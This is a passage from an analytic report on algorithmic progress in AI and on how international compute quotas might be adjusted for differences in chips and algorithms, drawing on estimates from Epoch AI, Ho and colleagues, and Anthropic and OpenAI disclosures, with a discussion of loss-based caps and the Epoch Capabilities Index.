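The simplest way to measure progress is to fix a score on some test, list the models that reached it with less training compute than any before them, and see how quickly the compute required fell. This method needs few assumptions, but it usually leaves only a handful of models to fit a trend to. One such trend, found by Epoch AI, implied that the compute required fell 30,000-fold each year.

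MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) applied a version of this method to models from 2023 to 2025 and found that the compute needed to match a level of capability already reached fell 16- to 60-fold a year. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that the result depended mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used huge amounts of compute to make up for poor algorithms. A model that wasted compute can be matched with much less, so the high figure may mostly reflect how inefficient those two models were.

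Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a statistical model instead. They first had to put models that had taken different tests on a single scale. They assumed that a model's score depends on the difference between its capability and the difficulty of the test, along an S-shaped curve, and fitted this to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. On the resulting scale, GPT-4 comes out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. They then related capability to training compute:

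C = k × ln(F) + b

Here C is capability, F is the number of training operations, k is how much capability increases with extra compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data.

Developers increased compute and improved their algorithms at the same time, so it's hard to tell which of the two made models better. To separate these effects, Ho and colleagues first estimated k from three of Meta's Llama families. Within each family, Meta had trained models of several sizes with the same recipe, so only compute differed. The average k was 0.168. Ho and colleagues then fixed k at this value and calculated b for every other model whose training compute was known. Among models that advanced the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

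Sixfold is a very rough number. The value of k comes from three lines, each fitted to four models, all from one company. The first Llama family alone would give a fivefold yearly gain, the second a fourfold gain, and Llama 3.1 a 20-fold gain. Across the three families, the possible range is 1 to 50 times. Ho and colleagues distrusted the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to drop it. Their central estimate was higher, at ninefold, when they followed the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable models.

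Other estimates are just as uncertain. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), which measures capability by the length of the tasks a model can complete, estimates the gain at about 3.5-fold.

| Source | Yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed capability |
|---|---|
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | about 3.5× |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× (1–50×) |
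| Epoch AI, best guess including post-training | 10× (2–50×) |
| MIRI, catching up with existing models | 16–60× |

Some statistical estimates assume that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given time. This source of error matters especially for quotas, where the question is how much developers' algorithms differ. Epoch AI reports an argument by the researcher Parker Whitfill that dropping the assumption could lower one well-known estimate by up to a factor of nine.

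A constant yearly rate is also doubtful. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index of capabilities has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The speedup roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. Most of the estimates above cover these models poorly because developers have published little about the compute they use in post-training.

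### Gains that depend on scale

Ho and colleagues assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption and found that it is wrong for the most important innovations.

They began with a small modern transformer, undid its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same error. Most of the improvements had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Then they trained transformers and LSTMs, the architecture that transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one that took more compute.

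Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these curves to the size of training runs in 2023 and could account for a 3,360-fold gain over the LSTM. Measured in logarithms, 88% of that gain came from two innovations whose value depends on scale: the transformer and Chinchilla scaling, a correction to how developers divide compute between larger models and more text. The researchers concluded that algorithmic progress had benefited developers with a lot of compute more than smaller ones.

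Epoch AI points out that the conclusions about 10²³ operations are extrapolated from experiments that stopped at 10¹⁸. The experiments also left out better data, which may be the larger part of progress. There is also some contrary evidence for developers of the same generation. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* compared Meta's Llama 3.1 models with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models and found the same relationship between compute and capability in both families. Every leading developer already uses transformers, so the big differences in scaling that Gundlach and colleagues found may lie more between generations than between rival developers.

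Still, scale dependence would change a quota's effect on the gap. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which the mixture-of-experts design improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a run of 10²⁰ operations but fourfold in one of 10²⁵. If a leading developer's secret methods behave like that, its advantage will be larger at the frontier than under a strict quota. A correction calculated from frontier models would then give the lagging developer too much compute.

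Algorithmic progress might also slow down. Researchers measured the rates in the table while training compute was growing about fourfold a year, and some of the apparent progress may have come from running known algorithms at larger scale. A quota that froze the size of training runs would stop that part, but probably not all progress. Epoch AI notes that capabilities recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the best explanation.

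### Converting a lag into compute

If sixfold a year is the right rate of algorithmic progress, a developer whose algorithms are *m* months behind the leader's needs 6^(m/12) times as many operations to train an equally good model.

| Lag in algorithms | At 3× a year | At 6× a year | At 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 7 months | 1.9 | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| 9 months | 2.3 | 3.8 | 5.6 |

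Outsiders can see how far a developer lags in capability, but not how far behind its algorithms are. The capability lag is the time since the leader had a model as good as the follower's newest one. The follower may be behind because it had worse methods, fewer chips, or both. Putting the whole lag into the formula treats all of it as a lag in algorithms.

We can roughly separate the two causes using the coefficients from Ho and colleagues. Frontier capability rose by 0.55 points a year on their scale, which is equivalent to multiplying effective compute by e^(0.55/0.168), or about 26. Better algorithms contributed a factor of 6, and larger training runs contributed the remaining factor of 4.5. A developer nine months behind in capability therefore trails the leader in effective compute by a factor of 26^(9/12), or about 12. To find its gap in algorithms, we divide this by the ratio of the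 leader's training compute to its own. The gap in algorithms is a factor of three if the leader used four times as many operations, and there is none if the leader used twelve times as many.

The shortcut gives 3.8 in both cases. It is correct only if the follower trained with as much compute as the leader was using nine months earlier. It overstates the gap in algorithms if the follower used less compute than that, and understates it if the follower used more. Since lagging developers are mostly short of chips, the shortcut will usually overstate the gap. A quota that corrected for weak chips and then for the whole lag would compensate these developers twice for the same shortage.

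### Kimi K3 and the Claude models

Developers rarely say how much compute they use, so there is little evidence to test this. The best recent information comes from Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), who wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that public estimates had typically been too high. In the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) quotes Anthropic as adding that many used "considerably less" and reports a clarification that the figure includes post-training.

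The AI Diffusion Rule's country cap allowed 10²⁶ operations in about two months. Even under that cap, a developer with Anthropic's methods could have trained most of that year's Claude models.

Vladimir Nesov, commenting on backslashN's post, thinks Anthropic's strongest model line, Mythos and Fable, may be an exception that used more compute. His working guess for Fable 5 is 3 × 10²⁶.

Anthropic also made the closest thing to a direct comparison between developers. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its peers, though it cannot see their data. Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold at which US regulation applies from 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁵, and McCandlish expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most other developers. A company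 may overstate its own efficiency, but this claim is a bit more credible because it came with support for a rule that would bring more of Anthropic's own models under regulation.

The best Chinese case is Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate its compute at 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, which Moonshot hasn't confirmed. According to *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, an explainer from Tencent's technology news service 腾讯科技, Moonshot has not disclosed the number or type of its chips, the amount of text or the hours of computing. The explainer does give the number of active weights per token, about 104 billion. By the rule of thumb used for LongCat-2.0, the estimate implies about 38 trillion tokens of text. That is close to what Meituan reported for LongCat-2.0, so the estimate is at least plausible.

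Moonshot says on the Kimi website that K3 trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall but consistently beats the other models Moonshot tested. The next table shows what Moonshot's gap in algorithms would be for different lags and different amounts of compute used by the leading model. The last three columns divide the gap in effective compute by the ratio of training compute. A number below 1 means that Moonshot would be the more efficient developer.

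| K3's lag in capability | Shortcut | Leader used 5 × 10²⁵ | Leader used 10²⁶ | Leader used 3 × 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 7 months | 2.8 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| 9 months | 3.8 | 5.6 | 2.8 | 0.9 |

The shortcut overstates Moonshot's gap at every lag if the leading model used 10²⁶ operations or more, but understates it at the longer lags if Anthropic's "considerably less" means something like 5 × 10²⁵. The result therefore depends on how much compute the leading model used, which only its developer knows, and on the pace of progress. Ho and colleagues found that frontier capability has risen by 0.69 points a year since the spring of 2024. At that pace, every figure in the last three columns would be higher, and those for a nine-month lag would nearly double.

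Comparing two equally capable models would be cleaner, because the ratio of their training compute would give the gap in algorithms without a yearly rate. Suppose some Claude model is exactly as good as K3. If training it took 10²⁶ operations, Moonshot got the same result with a quarter of the compute, but if it took 10²⁵, Moonshot needed 2.4 times as much. Anthropic's disclosure is consistent with either figure, since it gives only an upper limit and doesn't break it down by model.

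K3's compute figure also excludes the computation behind any other developers' models that helped train it. Anthropic has accused Moonshot of training on Claude's outputs. If that is true of K3, part of its apparent efficiency comes from computation Anthropic performed. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their estimate for this reason.

### How methods spread

Any correction for the gap, whatever its size, would have to keep up with the spread of methods between developers. The most obvious route is open publication. According to Tencent's explainer, the methods for splitting a huge model across thousands of chips come from work that Nvidia published in 2019 and 2021, which showed that 3,072 of its A100 chips could train a model with a trillion weights. Moonshot later described how it built K3 in the model's technical report. According to the report, new architecture, data and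 training methods made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale as its predecessor, K2, so a rival that adopted all of them might gain something similar. Open weights reveal less than a full report. Anyone can run them, adapt them and see the architecture, but they don't show what data the developer used or which experiments failed.

A developer can also work out a rival's method from the outside, and it helps a great deal to know that something is possible. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, despite limited public information. After OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1, several developers followed within months. One of their models, DeepSeek's R1, used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, compared with a speculative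 estimate of 4 × 10²⁵ for o1.

Copying a new method still takes time. Even a developer that understood the method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for a new training run, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. In practice, the developer also has to experiment first. Epoch AI notes that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that they can't simply copy what works.

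Researchers take knowledge with them when they change jobs, and some leave leading companies for smaller ones, such as the French developer Mistral. On balance, though, these moves may favor the leaders. Early-career research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to US institutions stay there.

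Theft could transfer the most at once. A developer that stole the leader's training code and data would gain the leader's efficiency, and one that stole the model's weights would not need to do the training run at all. It is hard to know how much theft has contributed so far, because successful thieves have good reason to hide it.

The leading developers clearly think their methods are worth protecting. When the evaluator METR studied how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative because it "could accelerate other AI developers" (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

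### Distillation

Distillation lets a developer benefit from a rival's algorithms without learning what they are. The developer trains its own model on answers collected from the rival's stronger model. The amount of data can be small. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distill DeepSeek-R1 into a smaller model, while MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

The compute savings from distillation are substantial but uneven. When developers distilled R1 into versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, the version with 32 billion weights scored 94.3% on a mathematics test, against R1's 97.3%. The gap was wider on a test of graduate-level science, where R1 scored 71.5%, the 32-billion-weight version 62.1%, and the version with 1.5 billion weights 33.8%. Distilled models also tend to do worse on knowledge outside the tests their developers aimed at, and distillation can't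 replace large-scale reinforcement learning. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation lets a developer reach broadly similar capability with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less.

One party's operations can add to another party's capability. A leading state could use its allowance to train a strong model and sell access to it, and a lagging state could then use that access to improve its own model with far fewer operations. Leading developers can restrict this by keeping their best models to themselves or selling them only to selected customers. If such restrictions work, the lagging state's apparent algorithmic efficiency will fall even though its researchers know as much as before. Any correction to the quota based on past performance would then be too small.

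There are some signs that China's lag is growing. Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu, said in early 2026 that the gap between US and Chinese AI may be widening. In April, Epoch AI found that the gap had stayed roughly constant by its own index, but thought American data center construction could widen it over the next few years. That growth would be due to chips. The shortcut would count it as a growing gap in algorithms, which would increase the recommended correction for developers whose methods hadn't got any worse.

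### Research under a compute cap

Finding better algorithms also takes compute, because researchers have to test their ideas. The evidence suggests that only a very strict quota would slow the leaders' research and let others catch up.

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) collected 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett estimated how many operations the original paper's experiments took and how fast the hardware was. The transformer needed only about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, on a machine with eight Nvidia chips from 2016. A quarter of the innovations needed hardly any operations, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware. Testing ZeRO, a method of spreading the data structures used in training a model over many chips, took the equivalent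 of about 50 H100s for a short time.

Barnett then estimated that about half of the innovations would have been possible under a cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, a model from 2019, and about half under a limit of eight H100s. By this measure, an unmonitored research group could have developed at least half of the innovations under the limit of 16 H100-equivalents in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. A national quota of 100,000 H100-equivalents, like the one in the example above, would have provided enough hardware for all the research that Barnett lists by name.

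The study probably understates the compute that research takes. It leaves out failed experiments and the later work of checking that a method still helps in large models. It also covers only published innovations in open models, though the most valuable ones may be secret, and it excludes post-training. Among innovations that needed a significant number of operations, the operations required grew 2.5-fold a year, and Barnett calculates that by 2028 a typical one would need 10²⁴ operations or about 1,000 H100s. At that point, a cap well below the frontier could slow research quite a lot. But the researchers had no strong reason to economize on compute, and some could have managed with less.

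The argument that research compute sustains a lead rests on how companies spend their money. AI developers use most of their compute for experiments, according to Epoch AI, and in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Kaplan credits algorithms with most of the recent growth in capability but still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

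These two bodies of evidence are more compatible than they seem. A small group can invent a good method on a few chips. A developer with thousands of chips can test hundreds of such ideas, including other people's published ones, and find which still work at full scale. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that testing at full scale is especially valuable, because an innovation that depends on scale may look useless in a small experiment.

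AI systems that do research could strengthen the advantage. A developer with more chips can run more copies of a better model to look for improvements. IT之家 reports that McCandlish expects capabilities to grow faster as AI takes over more of the work on algorithms, even if training runs don't get much larger. Only a quota on chips would limit the number of copies.

### Does scarcity make developers efficient?

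If a shortage of chips pushes developers to improve their algorithms, those with the fewest chips should have the best algorithms, and part of the gap would close by itself. Some developers fit this pattern. DeepSeek devised a form of attention that needs less memory and a reinforcement learning method that needs less compute, and other developers have copied both. Moonshot's K3 activates only 16 of its 896 experts for each token. Tencent's explainer presents K3's design as a response to limited hardware, since Moonshot probably had thousands of older Nvidia chips but no large supply of the newest racks. xAI, by contrast, had plenty of chips, and Epoch AI thinks its Grok 3 and Grok 4 models were inefficient for their size.

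Developers with small training runs can also take more risks with untested methods, because they lose much less than a leading company would if a run fails.

Epoch AI doubts that a shortage of chips gives poorer developers any overall advantage in finding new methods, and thinks the opposite is more likely. Anthropic spends more on compute than almost anyone and believes it is also the most efficient developer. The transformer, the scaling laws that developers use to decide how large to make a model, and reasoning models all came from Google and OpenAI, which had plenty of chips. Scarcity does seem to affect what kind of methods developers look for, but not necessarily how good they are at finding them.

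A strict quota would make compute scarce for the leaders too. Barnett thinks researchers might then turn to innovations that need little compute to develop and are most useful in small models. The leading companies would start that search with more experienced researchers, better data and records from years of large experiments, which a quota on chips would not take away.

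## How would a capability-adjusted quota be calculated?

A capability-adjusted quota is a nominal quota multiplied by a factor that cancels out an actor's disadvantages. If two states have equal quotas in H100-equivalents but one has Nvidia chips and better algorithms, correcting for chips alone would give the other state 1.2 to 1.5 times the nominal quota for training. Correcting for algorithms as well would give it 1.9 to 5.7 times the nominal quota, with most of that range due to uncertainty about the gap in algorithms. An agreement could avoid this calculation by capping models' capabilities instead, but OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about what such a cap should measure.

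### Correcting for chips

The simplest correction is an annex to the treaty that lists every type of chip and how many H100s it counts as. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose something similar for companies. Each company would log its chip-hours, convert them into one unit such as H100-equivalents, and publish the conversion ratios along with a breakdown of what it used the compute for, perhaps every two weeks. They aim to cap the share of compute that goes into making models more capable, which falls from 66% to 20% in their example. If the ratios for all of a company's chips are wrong by the same factor, that share stays correct but the company's total compute does not. The drafters of a quota on total compute therefore have to care much more about where the ratios come from.

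The parties could compare chips by their peak performance figures, which are public and free to collect. The H100-equivalent already does this, but it errs in opposite directions for training and inference. Alternatively, the parties could agree on a few test workloads, run them on each type of chip, and use the ratio of the measured results.

The ratio depends heavily on how the test is designed. Its designers would have to fix the model, number format, cluster size and duration. A one-hour test would miss the breakdowns that slow a training run lasting weeks. Software matters at least as much, since one Nvidia rack produced almost five times as many tokens with one serving program as with another. The fairest rule is probably to let each side use its best software, although the ratio would then partly measure programming skill.

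The tests would produce one ratio for training and another for inference, and a single quota needs a weighted average of the two. Let *w* be the share of time that the state with Nvidia chips spends on large training runs. To do the same work, the other state needs this many Ascends per Nvidia chip:

r = w × r(training) + (1 − w) × r(inference)

The table uses values of 9 for training and 3.1 for inference, the middle of the ranges estimated for the B300 and the Ascend 950DT. The last column shows how many Ascends would match the 29,000 B300s that fill a quota of 100,000 H100-equivalents.

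| Share of time on large training runs | Ascends per B300 | Ascends allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.1 | 91,000 |
| 20% | 4.3 | 126,000 |
| 50% | 6.1 | 177,000 |
| 80% | 7.8 | 229,000 |
| 100% | 9.0 | 264,000 |

The uncorrected quota allows 198,000 Ascends, which would be correct if large training runs took up 62% of the time. If training runs take up a fifth of the time, as Tech Buzz China and Cunningham's account of how developers spend compute suggests, the correction would lower the Huawei owner's quota by more than a third. So a hardware correction might not favor the state with the weaker chips.

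A weighted ratio also equalizes the two states only while both stick to the agreed mix. With the 50% ratio, a state that used all its Ascends for inference would have almost twice the capacity of a state that did the same with its B300s. Separate quotas for training and inference would fix this, but inspectors would then have to know what each chip was doing, which Dean and Larsen's logs are meant to record.

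### Adding a factor for algorithms

If the aim is equal capability in training, the formula follows from the definition of effective compute. Call the stronger state A and the weaker one B. Let Q be a state's quota in H100-equivalents, u its utilization and a its algorithmic efficiency. If both run their chips for the same length of time, their effective compute is equal when

Q_A × u_A × a_A = Q_B × u_B × a_B

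Solving for B's quota gives

Q_B = Q_A × (u_A × a_A) / (u_B × a_B)

If the quota counts training operations instead of chips, utilization drops out and only a_A/a_B remains.

For the chip term, u_A/u_B, we can use the estimate that equal quotas leave the owner of B300s 1.2 to 1.5 times ahead in training. For the algorithm term, a_A/a_B, we can use the factors of 1.6 and 3.8 that correspond to lags of three and nine months. Multiplying them gives B's quota as a multiple of A's:

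| | Algorithm gap 1.6 | Algorithm gap 3.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip gap 1.2 | 1.9 | 4.6 |
| Chip gap 1.5 | 2.4 | 5.7 |

If A may own 100,000 H100-equivalents, B may own between 192,000 and 570,000. Using the high chip estimate instead of the low one raises B's quota by 25%; doing the same for algorithms raises it by almost 140%. On a logarithmic scale, uncertainty about the algorithm gap accounts for about four-fifths of the range.

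Even this understates the uncertainty. The figures of 1.6 and 3.8 assume that algorithms improve sixfold a year. If they improve threefold to tenfold a year, the same lags give an algorithm term of 1.3 to 5.6, and B's quota could be 1.6 to 8.4 times A's. If B is behind only because it has fewer chips, the algorithm term should be 1 and B should get 1.2 to 1.5 times A's quota. If B's developers have become more efficient than A's, the term falls below 1 and the formula could give B a smaller quota than A. Moonshot may be an example, if the leading model used enough compute.

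The formula sets only the ratio between the quotas. Negotiators could raise B's quota, lower A's, or divide a fixed total. If they divided 200,000 H100-equivalents, B would get 131,000 and A 69,000 at the low end of the range, or B 170,000 and A 30,000 at the high end.

A quota corrected for training would be far too generous for inference. Under equal quotas, B already has about twice A's inference capacity. Multiplying B's quota by 1.9 to 5.7 would let it run roughly 4 to 13 times as many copies of the same model as A. If AI systems do much of the research, this advantage could matter more than the size of the largest training run. That is a strong reason to apply the formula only to training compute, if inspectors can tell training from inference.

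If a state has several developers, the calculation must also specify whose efficiency to use. Suppose B's best developer is as efficient as A's and accounts for half of B's compute, while the rest of B's developers need four times as many operations. B's developers together get 62.5% as much from their operations as A's would, so the formula gives B a factor of 1.6. But B's government could then give the whole quota to its best developer, which would have 1.6 times A's effective compute. Using the best developer's efficiency would prevent this, but it would give no help to the others.

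### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

The parties could measure efficiency with a reference training run. A's developer would train several models of increasing size with its own methods, and an evaluator would test them and plot score against compute. B's developer would then train one model with an agreed number of operations, and the evaluator would give it the same test. The evaluator would use the plot to find how much compute A's developer needed for that score.

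In an invented example, A's models score 40, 50 and 60 after 10²¹, 10²² and 10²³ operations, and B's model scores 45 after 10²². A's curve reaches 45 at about 3.2 × 10²¹ operations. B's developer therefore needed 3.2 times as many operations as A's to reach the same score, so a_A/a_B is 3.2.

Runs of this size need little hardware. Sixteen H100s can perform 10²² operations in under three weeks, and a larger cluster could do it in hours. Some evidence also suggests that the lookup would work. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) found that a simple power law describes how accuracy on several popular tests improves with the training budget, as long as the ratio of training text to model size stays the same.

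A small run may understate the gap for states training near the frontier, because some of the leader's methods may help only at large scale. Ideally, the test run would be as large as the largest one the quota allows, but this would use up much of the allowance being measured.

The evaluator also has to decide who supplies the training text. If both developers use a common dataset, the test ignores differences in their data, and those differences may account for most of the gap. If each developer uses its own data, the result depends on how closely that data resembles the test text. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) found that the training data and the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) determine how a model's error on one body of text relates to its error on another. Model size and optimizer settings had little effect on this relationship.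 A test on English code and a test on Chinese prose could therefore give quite different values of a_A/a_B for the same two developers.

The alternative is to infer efficiency from models already released, as Ho and colleagues did. This captures everything that went into the model, including data and post-training. But it requires knowing each model's training compute, which the leading developers mostly keep secret. The Kimi K3 estimates changed severalfold depending on how much compute the leading model was assumed to have used.

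### Effective compute in company policies

Two AI companies, each with full access to its own data, have tried to use effective compute to decide when to run safety tests. OpenAI (2023), in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, promised evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled or a major algorithmic breakthrough occurred. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) set the threshold at a fourfold increase. If effective compute grew 26-fold a year, as Ho and colleagues' coefficients imply, a frontier developer would cross OpenAI's threshold about every eleven weeks and Anthropic's about every five months.

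Anthropic's definition of effective compute was similar to the one based on the reference run. Effective compute had increased K-fold if a model improved on relevant tasks as much as the company's baseline model would have if trained with K times the compute. The baseline was Anthropic's own earlier model, so the company never had to compare itself with a rival.

Even so, Anthropic had no way to convert post-training improvements into effective compute, so it counted them in calendar time and required new tests after six months' worth had accumulated. In the policy, it called the measurement an open research question and warned that another metric might replace it. An earlier version had also required a sixfold safety margin, but Anthropic (2026) says in its log of policy changes that its techniques could not predict such a margin with confidence.

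Both companies later changed their triggers. The testing rules in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) cover every frontier model it plans to release, agents that substantially advance the frontier, and updates with unexpectedly large gains. They don't mention effective compute. OpenAI explained that advances in reasoning could produce new capabilities with less training than before. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. According to online notes titled *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, the company must now discuss the risks of any new model that is "significantly more capable" than those in its last risk report.

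This is discouraging for an algorithm factor in a treaty. A bad trigger makes a company run a test unnecessarily or too late, whereas a bad factor could double a state's quota. The companies were also measuring only themselves.

### Capping loss instead of compute

A cap on an outcome needs neither chip ratios nor algorithm factors, because a model's capability already reflects both. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed basing such limits partly on pretraining loss. The proposal is for AI developers, but states could adopt the same idea.

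During pretraining, a model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e to the power of the loss. A loss of 0.99 corresponds to a perplexity of 2.7, which is the same uncertainty as a choice among 2.7 equally likely tokens.

OpenAI measures loss on some of its own code that it keeps out of the training data. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Under the proposal, developers would adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a particular milestone.

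An advantage of limiting loss rather than compute is that the limit stays the same when a better algorithm lets a developer reach it with fewer operations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR staff member who prefers loss to compute for this reason. There is also evidence that loss tracks ability. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that models with the same loss performed alike on other tasks, even when they differed in size and amount of training text.

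But Du and colleagues used the same data and tokenizer throughout, while rival developers use different ones. Suppose one tokenizer splits a passage into 250 tokens and another splits it into 200. A model with a loss of 1.0 per token on the 250 tokens has a total error of 250, while a model with a loss of 1.2 per token on the 200 tokens has a total error of 240. The second model predicts the passage better but has a higher loss per token. Dividing total error by the passage's length in bytes would correct for the different tokenizers, but not for the different training data. Kaplan points out that each company measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the curves but not their heights.

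Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to Pachocki and named three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. The most important is that loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds after pretraining. The scores below come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number.

| Model | Pretraining loss (OpenAI's scale) | Capability score |
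|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". Mowshowitz makes a similar point about OpenAI's whole curve, which shows little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart.

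Kaplan's other two drawbacks are that developers could shift the number by changing how they organize training or format the test, and that a limit would give them a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks "may be a more dangerous path". Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes another of Anthropic's concerns, that developers could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train and then make a large jump once the limit rose.

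The table is convincing evidence against a limit on loss alone, but weaker evidence against Pachocki's proposal, which includes other measurements. Kaplan also accepts that loss is useful and wants companies to share it. Kaplan's alternative would combine a capability score taken after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Only the capability score resembles a quota on strength, since the other two are meant to measure danger more directly.

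An outcome cap does not limit how many copies of a permitted model a state may run. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce about 26 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026. If two states had equally good models but had to rely on these two suppliers, the one with Nvidia chips could still do far more with its model. An agreement meant to equalize total AI capability would also need a quota on inference.

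### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index is a public attempt to produce the single score that Kaplan's first measure needs. It grew out of Ho and colleagues' work and uses the same S-shaped curve, which comes from item response theory, a method for scoring human tests. The formula for a model's expected score on a test is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α describes how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If α is 1, a model that scores 88% is two units above the difficulty and a model that scores 27% is one unit below, so their capabilities are three units apart. Epoch AI finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the available results, then rescales them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150.

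A model can be scored without taking every test, which is useful because old tests become too easy. But the score depends on which tests and models are included. Anthropic added hundreds of benchmarks, mostly its own, and *Epoch AI*, a set of online notes, says the resulting scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. A treaty would have to specify the version of the index as well as the limit.

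Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises the deeper objection that capability has no natural scale. One degree Celsius is the same increase at any temperature, but nobody knows whether going from 130 to 140 on the index is as large an improvement as going from 140 to 150. The S-shaped curve in the formula determines the size of the steps, and other curves can fit the data about as well. If different tests have differently shaped curves, only the ranking of the models is reliable. Lewis also points out that researchers design benchmarks to distinguish between current models, so the apparent pace of progress partly reflects which tests they chose to build.

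How much this objection matters depends on how an agreement uses the index. A cap uses only the order of the scores, since an inspector has to decide whether a model is above or below the line. The objection also has little effect on the reference run, which measures how much compute A's developer needed to match B's score. Renumbering the scale wouldn't change that amount, at least if A has trained a model that closely matches B's. The objection is much more damaging to estimates like those of Ho and colleagues, which assume that a point of capability corresponds to the same amount of compute everywhere on the scale.

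Lewis's argument also makes it hard to choose the line. If equal steps on the index don't mean equal steps in capability, nobody can say in advance how dangerous a model scoring 170 would be. Loss has the same problem, and Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky saying that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

The measurements may also be getting worse. METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it was finding it harder to rule out that its models had reached its threshold for automated AI research, and that doing so took more subjective judgment than it would like.

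### How quickly a factor goes out of date

A factor that is right on the day of signing can be wrong within a year. The table gives four examples. The software example compares, per H100-equivalent, an H100 with a 910C before and after the Shenzhen engineers tuned it. The lag examples assume sixfold yearly progress.

| What changes after signing | Factor at signing | Correct factor later | Weaker state's quota, relative to the correct one |
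|---|---|---|---|
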